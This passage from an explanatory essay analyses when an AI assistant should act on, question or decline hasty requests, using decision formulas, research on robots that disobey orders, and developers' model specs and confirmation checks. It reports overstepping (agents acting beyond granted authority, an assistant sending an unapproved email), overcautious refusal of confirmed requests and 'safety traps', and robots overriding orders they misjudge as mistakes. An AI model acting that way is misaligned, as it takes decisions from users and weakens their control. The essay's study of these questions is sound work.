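Only the cancellation is worth questioning, even though the song is the more offhand request. A mistake is eight times as likely with the song, but the loss from wrongly cancelling the trip is 800 times as large. Stakes often matter more than haste because the chance of a mistake can't exceed 100%, while the possible loss has no such limit.

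This also limits how useful a haste detector can be. In the earlier example, q fell to about 70% when the imaginary detector flagged a request and rose to nearly 99% when it didn't. At $1 a question, a flagged request is worth questioning if a mistake would cost more than about $3.40, and an unflagged one if it would cost more than about $87. The detector therefore changes what the assistant should do only when the cost of a mistake falls between those two amounts.

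Making an action reversible reduces L. If the assistant moves files to a recycling folder, fixing a mistake might take $2 worth of the user's effort. Even if q is only 60%, a question would prevent an average loss of 80 cents, which is less than the question costs. Designers may therefore achieve more by adding an undo button than by trying to read the user's mood, as long as users notice mistakes while they can still undo them.

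Some losses have no obvious price, such as the harm from sending a former partner a message and regretting it. Suppose the user would pay $200 to take the message back, and being asked a question before sending it is a $1 inconvenience. The question is then worth asking whenever the chance of regret is above 0.5%. But an assistant that picks the $200 figure itself is judging how much the relationship matters to the user.

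### Two thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out this three-way choice for LookOut, an experimental Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in the details when it was high. LookOut dealt with help that people hadn't requested, but the same reasoning applies to a request that someone may not stand by.

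Asking is better than declining when q is above c ÷ B, and better than acting when q is below 1 − c ÷ L. For the trip, the assistant should therefore ask if q is between 1% and 99.75%. For the song, a $1 question isn't worthwhile at any value of q.

Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. When someone is rushed, failing to help them may be worse, which is a reason to act at a lower probability. But someone running for a train has also probably thought less about the request, which lowers q and favors asking, while having less time for questions, which raises c and favors acting. If a question would make them miss the train and cost them $25, the assistant should cancel the trip without asking when q is 95%.

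When questions take little effort to answer and users answer them accurately, the assistant hardly ever has a reason to decline a request. It would decline to cancel only if it believed there was less than a 1% chance that the user really wanted to.

### A hasty yes

People who make a request in haste may also confirm it in haste. If asking catches only a share r of mistakes, the assistant still carries out the rest, and the formula becomes:

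Average value of asking = qB − (1 − r)(1 − q)L − c

Asking is now better than acting only when c < r(1 − q)L. If the question about the trip would catch only 3% of mistakes (r = 0.03), because the user is furious or has stopped reading confirmation messages, it prevents an average loss of 60 cents but costs $1, so it is no longer worth asking. With these figures, a question has to catch more than 5% of mistakes to be worth the $1.

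Questions can also stop people from doing what they really want to do. Suppose 5% of the users who would stand by the cancellation give up because the question is tiresome. That costs an average of $4.75 a request, and the question would have to catch about 29% of mistakes to make up for it.

More troublingly, a low r can lead the assistant to refuse a request the user has confirmed. Suppose q for the trip is only 50% and r is still 0.03. Acting would lose the user $150 on average and asking would lose $145, so under the formulas, the assistant should decline even after the user has said yes. It would be refusing because it had assumed in advance that the user's answer meant almost nothing. Feinberg's soft paternalist could accept this only if the user really were incapable of a sufficiently voluntary answer, and a designer could justify almost any refusal by assuming a low enough r. It may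 be better to wait and ask later. If the user would catch 90% of mistakes at nine in the morning, asking then would be worth $29 on average, minus any loss from waiting.

An assistant could also ask more than once. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a case in which a person wants one of two things but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each round of questions reduces the value of the result by 1%. The best policy is to ask for confirmation once before acting and to start again if the two answers differ. This reduces the error rate from 10% to about 1.2%. Requiring a third matching answer would reduce it to about 0.1%, but the extra delay would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

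This works because the errors are independent, like separate slips of the finger. A second yes from someone who is still angry adds little.

### Choosing what to ask and when

A real request can usually go wrong in more than one way, and the assistant could ask about any of them. Economists and statisticians use the term "value of information" for how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1956 and 1966. In the simple case with a reliable answer, this value is the smaller of (1 − q)L and qB.

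In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into language models. For each question it could ask, the model estimates how likely each answer is, what it would do given that answer, and how much asking would improve the result on average. It subtracts a penalty for asking, then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

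In one test, the models had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10. When each question deducted 0.05 points, the method scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best of several simpler rules that the researchers had tuned for the task. When each question deducted 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. Across all the tests, it matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions. But the models' probability estimates were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and an assistant's estimate of whether a particular person will regret something could easily be even less reliable.

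These tests were about missing information. A user who asks for a flight to London without naming an airport can correctly say which one they want even when angry, but they may find it much harder to say whether they will still want the trip next week.

Some questions are also more disruptive than others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) treat interrupting someone, answering and waiting as separate burdens. They show that an agent with other work to do can sometimes gain by asking earlier, because the person can reply while it continues working. An assistant could ask about the fare and look up the hotel's refund rules while it waits. It could withdraw the question if it found an email in which the user had already accepted the fee.

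Wang and colleagues also consider several agents that share one person's attention. Answering one agent's question delays the others, so no agent can determine the best order for the questions from its own task alone. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for these delays reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Their model assumes that people answer correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where someone says yes too hastily.

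In a longer task, the assistant also has to decide when to ask questions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) asked 48 people to supervise AI agents and repair their mistakes. Most of them (81%) preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming once at the end, and doing so reduced task time by 13.54%. It let them catch the agents' errors before later steps built on them. For a hasty request, the assistant should ask before the first step that the user can't undo.

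Assistants also have an option between asking and acting. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a mode called "assist", in which an agent provides a draft or suggestion that the user can reject. The assistant could write the cancellation email and leave it unsent, so a user who still wants to cancel in the morning would only need to send it.

### A robot that sometimes disobeys

An assistant that has worked for someone for years could use their earlier requests to judge the latest one. It might conclude that an instruction was a mistake and do something else. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal account of when this would help. In each round, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot, which can't ask questions, either obeys or takes a different action.

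The person and the robot have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The value of an action is the sum of its features, such as its price or how long it takes, weighted by the person's preferences. The robot can see the features but has to infer the weights from the person's orders.

The person is "noisily rational", meaning that they usually order what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes. The chance that they order a particular action is proportional to e^(value ÷ β). Here β measures how noisy they are, and has nothing to do with the beta of present bias. When β is close to 0, they nearly always order the best action, and when it is very large, they order almost at random. With two options, the chance of ordering the better one would be:

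| Noise | Better option is worth 2 units more | Better option is worth 8 units more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.5 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| β = 2 | 73% | 98% |
| β = 20 | 52% | 60% |

A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This describes an inattentive person reasonably well, but not an angry one, who may make their worst mistakes about the things that matter most to them.

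Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that a robot follows an order. They define its autonomy advantage as how much better off the person is, on average, with the robot's choices than if it followed every order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, because it can never do better than the person's own decisions.

Suppose a traveller orders an aisle or a window seat for each flight. The seat they prefer is worth 2 units more to them, and β is 2. They have ordered an aisle seat eight times and a window seat twice, the second time today. A robot that initially treated both preferences as equally likely would now assign a 99.8% probability to the traveller preferring the aisle. It would treat today's order as a mistake and book an aisle seat.

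The main theorem shows that such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided that it draws the correct inferences about the person from their orders. The robot uses all the orders so far, including the latest, to work out the average value of each available action. It can always choose the ordered action, and it disobeys only when it expects another action to have a better result. Because its inferences are correct, its expectations are right on average.

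A second theorem shows that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a mistaken order. As the robot learns more, the advantage of acting on its own judgment instead of always obeying approaches its maximum, and eventually the robot follows orders only when they are the best choice.

Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot chose each round from ten actions, each described by ten features, with β set to 2. They drew the features and the person's weights at random. As predicted, the robot did better than an obedient one and became less obedient over time. When the simulated person was noisier, the robot eventually gained more by departing from their orders, but it learned more slowly because each order revealed less.

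The robot in these simulations used a simple method called maximum likelihood. It chose the weights that made the person's orders most probable, without prior assumptions about what people tend to want. After a single order, those are weights that make the ordered action the best one, so the robot obeys as long as such weights exist. If any robot that infers preferences from orders would follow a new user's first order, this one will too.

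The simple method is also less affected by a wrong estimate of β, the parameter for how noisy the person's orders are. An error in β scales all the inferred weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot weighs the orders against its prior assumptions, and an error in β can change how much each counts.

### When the robot is missing something

The theorem holds only if the robot's model of the person includes everything they care about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that mattered to the simulated person, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed. They warned that the advantage of letting a robot disobey can easily turn into a loss.

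A user's instruction looks most irrational when the assistant doesn't know the reason for it. The traveller might want a window seat today because the flight crosses the Alps. If the robot's model includes legroom and price but not the view, it will treat a good order as a mistake. An assistant that knows about the user's money and love of the beach, but not about the person they would be sharing a room with, will see little reason to cancel the trip.

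Giving the robot extra, irrelevant features did far less harm. The robot still did better than an obedient one, and it was more obedient than it would have been with the correct features. This suggests that designers should err toward allowing for too many possible motives rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to test whether the robot's model of the person is missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds, then checks whether it would have obeyed each of those orders if that order had come first. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't. Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the guarantee depends on the robot's beliefs being correct, and that the test can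 miss some errors in the robot's model.

Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now it is critical that they err on the side of obedience.

Later researchers developed the idea of detecting missing features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) considers someone who keeps pushing a robot arm closer to a table, when the robot's model of what people want doesn't include distance to the table. Nothing in that model explains the pushing, so the robot becomes less confident that it understands what the person wants. An assistant could likewise treat a baffling request as a reason to ask a question, rather than as evidence that the user is acting irrationally.

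A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, this leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the airline would move the trip to another month for free, but the user doesn't know that. An assistant that assumed they knew would take "cancel the whole trip" to mean they had considered the offer and turned it down.

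### Mistakes that lean one way

People's mistakes often lean in a particular direction, unlike those of the noisily rational person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A robot that treated these biases as random noise could end up with a worse idea of what the person wanted than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether.

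A robot that modelled the bias correctly, however, could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way in traffic whether they like to go fast or slowly. A short-sighted driver who likes speed tries to overtake at once, while one who prefers to go slowly doesn't, so the robot can tell which they prefer. Knowing the kind of bias helped even when the robot misjudged its strength. Similarly, an assistant might learn more from a user's late-night messages if it knew that quarrels made this user want to cancel things than if it treated the cancellations as random slips.

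No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in the worst case, a tiny error in a model of how someone behaves can produce an enormous error about what they want. But their worst case is contrived, since the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the choices the robot observes. If we assume, roughly, that coming to like chocolate more never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla, then the expected error about what the person wants is at most proportional to the error in the model. This assumption holds for many natural biases, though Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

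*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how far people's behaviour can depart from standard models such as noisy rationality before inferences about their preferences go wrong.

### From ten features to a house

Early work of this kind used very small problems, often with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible houses they were building. The assistant watched what the player did, estimated what the finished house would look like, and planned its next action accordingly. When a player knocked a block off a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

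Players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 for an actual expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions to finish the house with the new assistant than on their own.

Laidlaw and colleagues had to simulate players to train the assistant, but those that were close to perfectly rational were poor stand-ins for real players. They completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players completed 25%. The most useful simulations combined planning with imitation of what people had done. An assistant trained on users who are too rational may be badly prepared for a user who has just had a quarrel.

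The players were given a particular house to build, so they had no reason to ask themselves whether they wanted it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training chatbots in a similar way but had not yet done so.

A robot can also be too careful. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) shows that intelligent disobedience, the idea behind the care-home robot, can create a "safety trap", where the assistant keeps avoiding harm but the person never gets what they asked for. An assistant that put off the cancellation every time the user sounded upset might never make it for someone who was upset about the trip itself.

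### The value of deciding for oneself

In Milli and colleagues' model, only the result counts. If the robot books a better seat than the one the traveller ordered, the traveller is better off, and being overruled does them no harm.

Most people seem to care who decides. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed an experimental method for separating the value people place on making a decision from the benefits they expect it to bring. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that tested whether people value this right because they want power, independence from others or self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

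This value is easy to add to the formulas. If overruling the traveller gets them a seat worth $2 more on average, but they would pay $5 not to be overruled, the robot should obey. Asking a question avoids most of this loss because it leaves the decision with the user, although someone who values self-reliance may still resent having to justify a simple instruction.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that what people want to hand over to AI depends partly on whether they enjoy or value doing the activity themselves. A user may be glad to let an assistant fill in the refund form but prefer to write their own letter to the friend they were going to travel with. Even if the assistant could write a better letter, some of the letter's value would come from the user having written it.

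### Preferences that change

Milli and colleagues also assume that the person's preferences stay the same. Each order adds to the robot's evidence about those preferences, so it adapts more slowly if they change. If the traveller who has ordered the aisle eight times and the window twice developed a lasting preference for the window, they would have to order it seven more times before the robot booked one. If they had ordered the aisle 50 more times than the window, they would have to order the window 51 more times. Designers could make the robot give less weight to old orders, but its estimates would then be less accurate for people whose tastes hadn't changed.

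In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences have several layers, from immediate urges to lasting values, and that people form them partly by interacting with technology. They cite research showing that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

An offhand request may often involve a preference of that kind. The formulas treat q as a fact about the user that a question can reveal, but the question may also change q. A user who has barely thought about the trip and answers "yes, cancel it" may become more committed to cancelling by saying so. If they still agree with the decision at breakfast, it will be hard to tell whether they wanted to cancel all along or came to want it when the assistant asked.

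## What do current assistants do with hasty requests?

An assistant's developer writes a document describing how it should treat requests in general and trains the model to behave that way, rather than giving it a value of q for each message. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls these documents model specs and notes that leading developers around the world have begun to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI both discuss the gap between what a user asks for and what the user wants, but they handle it somewhat differently.

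### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long description of the character and judgement the company hopes they will have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), as the description is called, lists five things Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. The last column of the table below shows how they might apply to the trip.

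| What Claude should attend to | What it covers | The trip at one in the morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate desires | The outcome the user wants from this exchange, taken neither too literally nor too liberally | To be rid of the trip, unless the "ugh" means they are only complaining |
| Final goals | The deeper aim behind the request | Perhaps to avoid a week with the person they quarrelled with |
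| Background desiderata | Standards the user takes for granted and might never mention | Not losing money they could have kept |
| Autonomy | The user's right to decide matters within their own life | It is their holiday and their $400 |
| Wellbeing | The user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests | They are upset, and it is late |

None of the five is about how much thought the user has given the request. The closest is an example under wellbeing, in which a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. That is a reason for Claude to be kind to a user under pressure, but the example doesn't imply that pressure makes the request less trustworthy.

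Askell and colleagues use the idea of a reflective preference to judge when reliance on Claude is acceptable. They want Claude to avoid encouraging people to depend on it, except for reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as that of someone who wants a piece of code and has no interest in learning to write it. Because the test is about habits, Claude could use it to judge whether a user is happy to leave all their travel bookings to an assistant, but it wasn't written for judging whether the same user meant what they typed last night.

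Two of the programming examples are more similar to the trip. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. By the same approach, Claude would mention the $400 and then cancel the trip if the user still wants to. The constitution also tells Claude to lean towards a person's autonomy when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves, and losing a fare is much less serious than most of the dangers this must cover.

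Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants. This guidance doesn't settle how to handle a request that is clear but possibly rash, such as "delete every photo of my ex, permanently, now". Claude could pause over that request only out of concern for the user's final goals or wellbeing, and it must judge for itself how far to act on that concern.

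Anthropic deliberately leaves much to the model's judgement because Askell and colleagues worry that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The same could plausibly happen with a rule like "always ask before spending money". A model that learned to ask in order to protect itself would probably ask in the wrong places and sound as if it just wanted sign-off.

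They also say that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe. An assistant that leaves the trip booked may leave the user worse off, even if nobody complains. But they accept that firm rules make sense when mistakes are severe enough, and permanently erasing ten years of photographs might be such a mistake.

### OpenAI's angry email

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) already urged extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It warns against deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." It tells the assistant to ask for confirmation before an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake. The assistant should also point out when a plan seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, then leave the decision to the user once they understand the concern.

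Those reasons concern stakes, ambiguity and error. They could apply to an enraged user if the assistant treated rage as a sign of error, but the 2025 guidance doesn't depend on the user's mood.

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025, then reorganised the whole document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their instructions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values that now structure the document as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening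 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec directly addresses requests that users may later regret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from it noting that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, and a chance to think more deliberately. GPT can raise these with the user when that seems appropriate, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI says it worries that a model that privately decides what people really want will slide into "paternalism or worse".

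This is very close to the distinction between actual and hypothetical reflection. If a user asks at night to cancel a trip, GPT is allowed to say something because it guesses they will feel differently in the morning, but it isn't allowed to keep the trip booked for that reason.

The three things GPT should consider call for different responses. If the user doesn't know about the $400, GPT can tell them in a sentence, whatever the hour or their mood. If they have forgotten that a second traveller would lose a room, GPT can remind them just as briefly. The third, giving the user a chance to think more deliberately, matters only if they are angry or rushed, and it is the only one that might call for waiting.

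Mowshowitz also reports that GPT should check with a person when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. Under OpenAI's approach, then, haste or anger is a reason for caution only when it suggests that the person might regret the request. Someone who mutters "turn the heating down" is as hasty as the angry emailer, but GPT has no reason to expect them to regret it.

The guidance doesn't specify how much friction is "appropriate." Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. The same complaint applies to the angry email, because waiting a moment before sending it does almost no harm and most people can remember an email they wish they had waited to send. It would be more instructive to know what GPT should do with a furious resignation letter from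 someone who has wanted to leave for a year, or with a user who has already said "yes, send it" and is being asked again.

### Which of two instructions wins

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for conflicting instructions, an instruction stops applying if a later message from a source with the same authority contradicts it. Engström's Alice would therefore play the Tuesday-night episode despite Saturday's rule, because both instructions come from the user and the later one overrides the earlier one.

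This is a sensible default for ordinary conversation, where people often correct themselves and expect the assistant to follow the correction. When someone has tried to bind themselves in advance, though, it favours what they want in the moment. There is an exception for instructions the assistant suspects are mistaken, but a user who wants another episode hasn't obviously made a mistake.

According to Mowshowitz, the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged in the new version, but OpenAI has added several pages on how to use past conversations and memories. GPT should use them to understand a request but not let them override its details. On that reading, Alice could mention Saturday's rule on Tuesday but would have no grounds to refuse. A user who wants real resistance would need a setting outside the conversation, such as a block that takes a day to lift.

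OpenAI has also moved its instruction to control and communicate side effects from the root level of authority, where nobody can override it, to the user level, where a hasty user can switch it off by saying so explicitly. Users can override a third level, guidelines, without even mentioning them, as when someone who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly permits swearing. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he relays an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

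A programmer who doesn't want an explanation of every file the assistant touches should be able to say so. But someone who types "just do it and stop asking me" at one in the morning is overriding the assistant's check in a state of mind in which it might have helped. A developer could reduce the problem by letting such a permission expire overnight, or by making the safeguard quick to turn on and slower to turn off, as with many account settings.

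Askell and colleagues similarly ask Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than of instructions to be more careful. They have in mind people who pretend to be a company or its staff, but the same approach would suit impulsive users. For example, "cancel everything and don't check with me again" might need scrutiny that "don't cancel after all" does not.

### Rules about words

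Other developers' rules are less relevant here, because most of them concern what a model may write. Google's 2024 guidelines for its Gemini app list kinds of output to avoid, such as instructions for self-harm and depictions of gore. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set limits on what the company's chatbots could say to users, including children. Such rules can stop a chatbot from writing something dangerous, but they don't apply to an email that contains nothing harmful and that the sender will soon regret. Constantin notes that Microsoft has had its own rulebook since September 2026.

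### Who makes the decision

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. To find out what assistants actually do, researchers have to test them or look at how people use them.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support people's ability to run their own lives. One of its six parts is about deferring important decisions. A language model writes messages from imaginary users who want the assistant to make a significant choice for them, and models also check that the messages suit the test. Another language model then marks the assistant's reply against a list of criteria. An assistant does well if it helps the person think but leaves the choice with them, and badly if it simply picks. The other five parts cover asking clarifying questions,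 avoiding manipulation of people's values, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries.

Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for human agency overall, with large differences between developers and between the six parts of agency support they measured. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models weren't consistently better. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the rankings are probably out of date. The unevenness is more interesting than the rankings because it suggests that an assistant can respect a user's choices well in some ways and poorly in others.

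The test on important decisions also covers only half of the problem. Its imaginary users want the assistant to decide for them, as in "should I take the job or not, just tell me". The user with the trip has already made a decision, or at least given an instruction. An assistant could get full marks for declining to make a user's career decision and still cancel the trip immediately when told to, because obeying the instruction also leaves the choice with the user. The part on clarifying questions doesn't fill the gap either, since it covers requests with something missing.

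A test for hasty requests would need pairs of messages that ask for the same action, one with signs of thought and one without, with the stakes varied across pairs. It would check whether an assistant asked more questions about the hasty ones, whether it asked only when the stakes justified it, and whether it accepted a clear yes. An assistant would fail if it never questioned anything or if it questioned every angry message about a restaurant table.

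### Messages that people wished they hadn't sent

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million real conversations between Claude and ordinary users from one week in December 2025. AI models read and classified each conversation so that the researchers could study the patterns without reading people's private messages themselves.

They were looking for conversations that might leave people less in charge of their own lives, and they distinguished three ways this could happen:

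| What might be distorted | What it means | Severe cases | Per million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The user's picture of reality becomes less accurate | About 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| Value judgements | The user adopts judgements that aren't really their own | About 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| Actions | The user acts in ways that don't fit their values | About 1 in 6,000 | 170 |

These figures count risky conversations, not proven harms, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. Severe cases are rare on all three measures, and milder ones are much more common. Rates were considerably higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters, where quarrels over holidays tend to come up.

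The third row is the closest to hasty requests. Typically, someone asked for help with a partner, a relative or a person they were attracted to, and Claude wrote the whole message. Some users appeared to send it word for word. A few came back with regrets, saying they should have listened to their own intuition or telling Claude "you made me do stupid things".

In most of these conversations, Claude couldn't send anything. Users had to copy the text into another app and send it themselves, which gave them a few seconds to reconsider, but they went ahead anyway. This is evidence that a little friction won't be enough to prevent hasty action, at least when the person already has a fluent, confident draft. An assistant with access to the user's messages would remove even that short delay.

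Some of these requests may not have been hasty, though. Someone could work on a message with Claude for an hour and still send words that don't sound like them. That user has thought plenty about the message, but some of the judgement wasn't theirs. Asking "is this how you would put it?" might help, whereas "are you sure?" wouldn't help much. The regret is also hard to interpret, because a person whose message got a warm reply would have had less reason to come back and complain.

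Sharma and colleagues also looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude's answers. Conversations with a greater risk of distortion got more approval than usual. Approval fell below usual when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, but users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs and acted on them stayed satisfied.

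People liked the help when they got it, but some liked it less after using it. An assistant that asks about the fee will presumably get lower immediate ratings than one that says "done!", which is awkward for any developer that trains its models on immediate approval.

### Doing more than the user asked

Some of the best-known complaints about assistants concern a different failure, which is acting without the user's permission. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of an investment firm, tried the Instinct assistant and reported that it had sent an email on her behalf. The email was innocuous. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) collects this and other testers' accounts, including one of an assistant that kept showing an inbox's contents hours after the user had withdrawn its access. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie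 Mellon University reported that AI agents exceeded the authority people had given them in 19.2% of test runs. This figure depends heavily on the tasks the testers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often assistants overstep in home use.

An assistant oversteps when it does something the user never asked for. The man who asked about a flight's cancellation terms had given a careful instruction, but the assistant went beyond it and he lost the flight. The user who said "cancel the whole trip" did ask for the cancellation, so an assistant that cancels the trip stays within its authority. If that turns out badly, the fault lies in the instruction, or at least in the moment when the user gave it.

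Overstepping and rash orders need different remedies. A developer can limit overstepping by giving the assistant narrower access, such as permission to read bookings but not change them, and by keeping a record of what it does. OpenAI's 2025 guidance uses an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers what the assistant may do, what side effects are acceptable (including time and money spent) and when it has to stop and ask. These measures don't protect a user from a rash order to cancel a booking, because the user gave the assistant access for that purpose and the order falls within the agreed scope.

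Assistants can also overstep when a hurried user gives an instruction so vague that almost any action would fit it. "Just sort out the holiday" could mean cancelling, rebooking or emailing the other traveller. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects models to fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. A person who has barely thought about the holiday leaves more details for the model to fill in and is less likely to have said which results would be unwelcome.

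An assistant can also overstep out of concern for the user. Suppose a user asks it to cancel a trip, and it decides they don't mean it. It leaves the trip booked and sends the other traveller a friendly note to smooth things over. Even if it has guessed correctly what the user will want the next morning, it has refused their request and taken an action nobody authorised. Anthropic and OpenAI both now encourage their models to consider what users want beyond their literal words. A developer that does this has to make sure it doesn't become permission for the models to act on whatever they infer.

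### What assistants check before they buy or send

Approval steps in products are cruder than the published guidance. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases. Users had to watch while the agent did certain sensitive tasks, such as sending email, and it would refuse some risky ones, such as bank transfers. That August, Anthropic described similar limits for a version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser. Claude asks before it publishes something, makes a purchase or shares personal data, and users choose which websites it can visit. In November 2025, Google said its Gemini Agent would seek confirmation before critical actions such as making purchases and sending messages.

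| Product | What leads to a check | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Purchases and other consequential actions | Gives permission, or watches while it works |
| Claude in Chrome (2025) | Publishing, buying, sharing personal data | Confirms the action |
| Gemini Agent (2025) | Purchases, messages and other critical actions | Confirms the action |
| ChatGPT Wallet (2026) | Every purchase | Reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint |

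All four decide whether to ask for confirmation based on the kind of action. An assistant with a rule about messages therefore asks before sending either a birthday greeting or a furious message to a former partner, and it asks in much the same way. This means the assistant doesn't have to judge the user's mood.

The categories don't always match how much harm an action can do. Cancelling a trip can cost $400, but neither that nor deleting photographs is a purchase, a publication or a message. Whether the assistant asks first will depend on how broadly it interprets "consequential" or "critical", and the developers' own examples mostly involve spending money or sending messages. A designer who started from the possible losses would more likely base the decision on how much the user could lose and whether they could get it back.

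Requiring a user to watch the agent send an email doesn't necessarily make them reconsider sending it. They may catch a wrong address, but an angry user is watching the agent do what their anger makes them want. The check was designed to catch the agent's errors and other people's attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page, and it does so whatever mood the user is in.

If a product lets users choose to be asked less often, one approval can also cover actions long afterwards. Someone tired of confirming things may hurriedly give a standing permission with grocery orders in mind, and later have it apply to a very different sort of message. It therefore matters how easily users can withdraw permission. According to the testers, Instinct took hours to act on a withdrawal of access that its user presumably expected to work at once. The AI Downside argues that stopping an assistant should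 be as easy as starting it.

Companies that handle purchases have another reason to keep the checks light, because some of the sales that a pause prevents would have earned them money. In the "No other objectives" section of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising its models' answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. An outsider could check this with late-night orders, by testing whether the assistant mentions the price and return policy to someone buying as readily as it mentions the fee to someone trying to cancel.

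## How could assistants be trained for this without taking decisions from users?

An assistant's habit of asking or not asking comes largely from its training, and much of that training relies on people's ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r:

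Chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then adjust the assistant so that it produces answers with higher scores.

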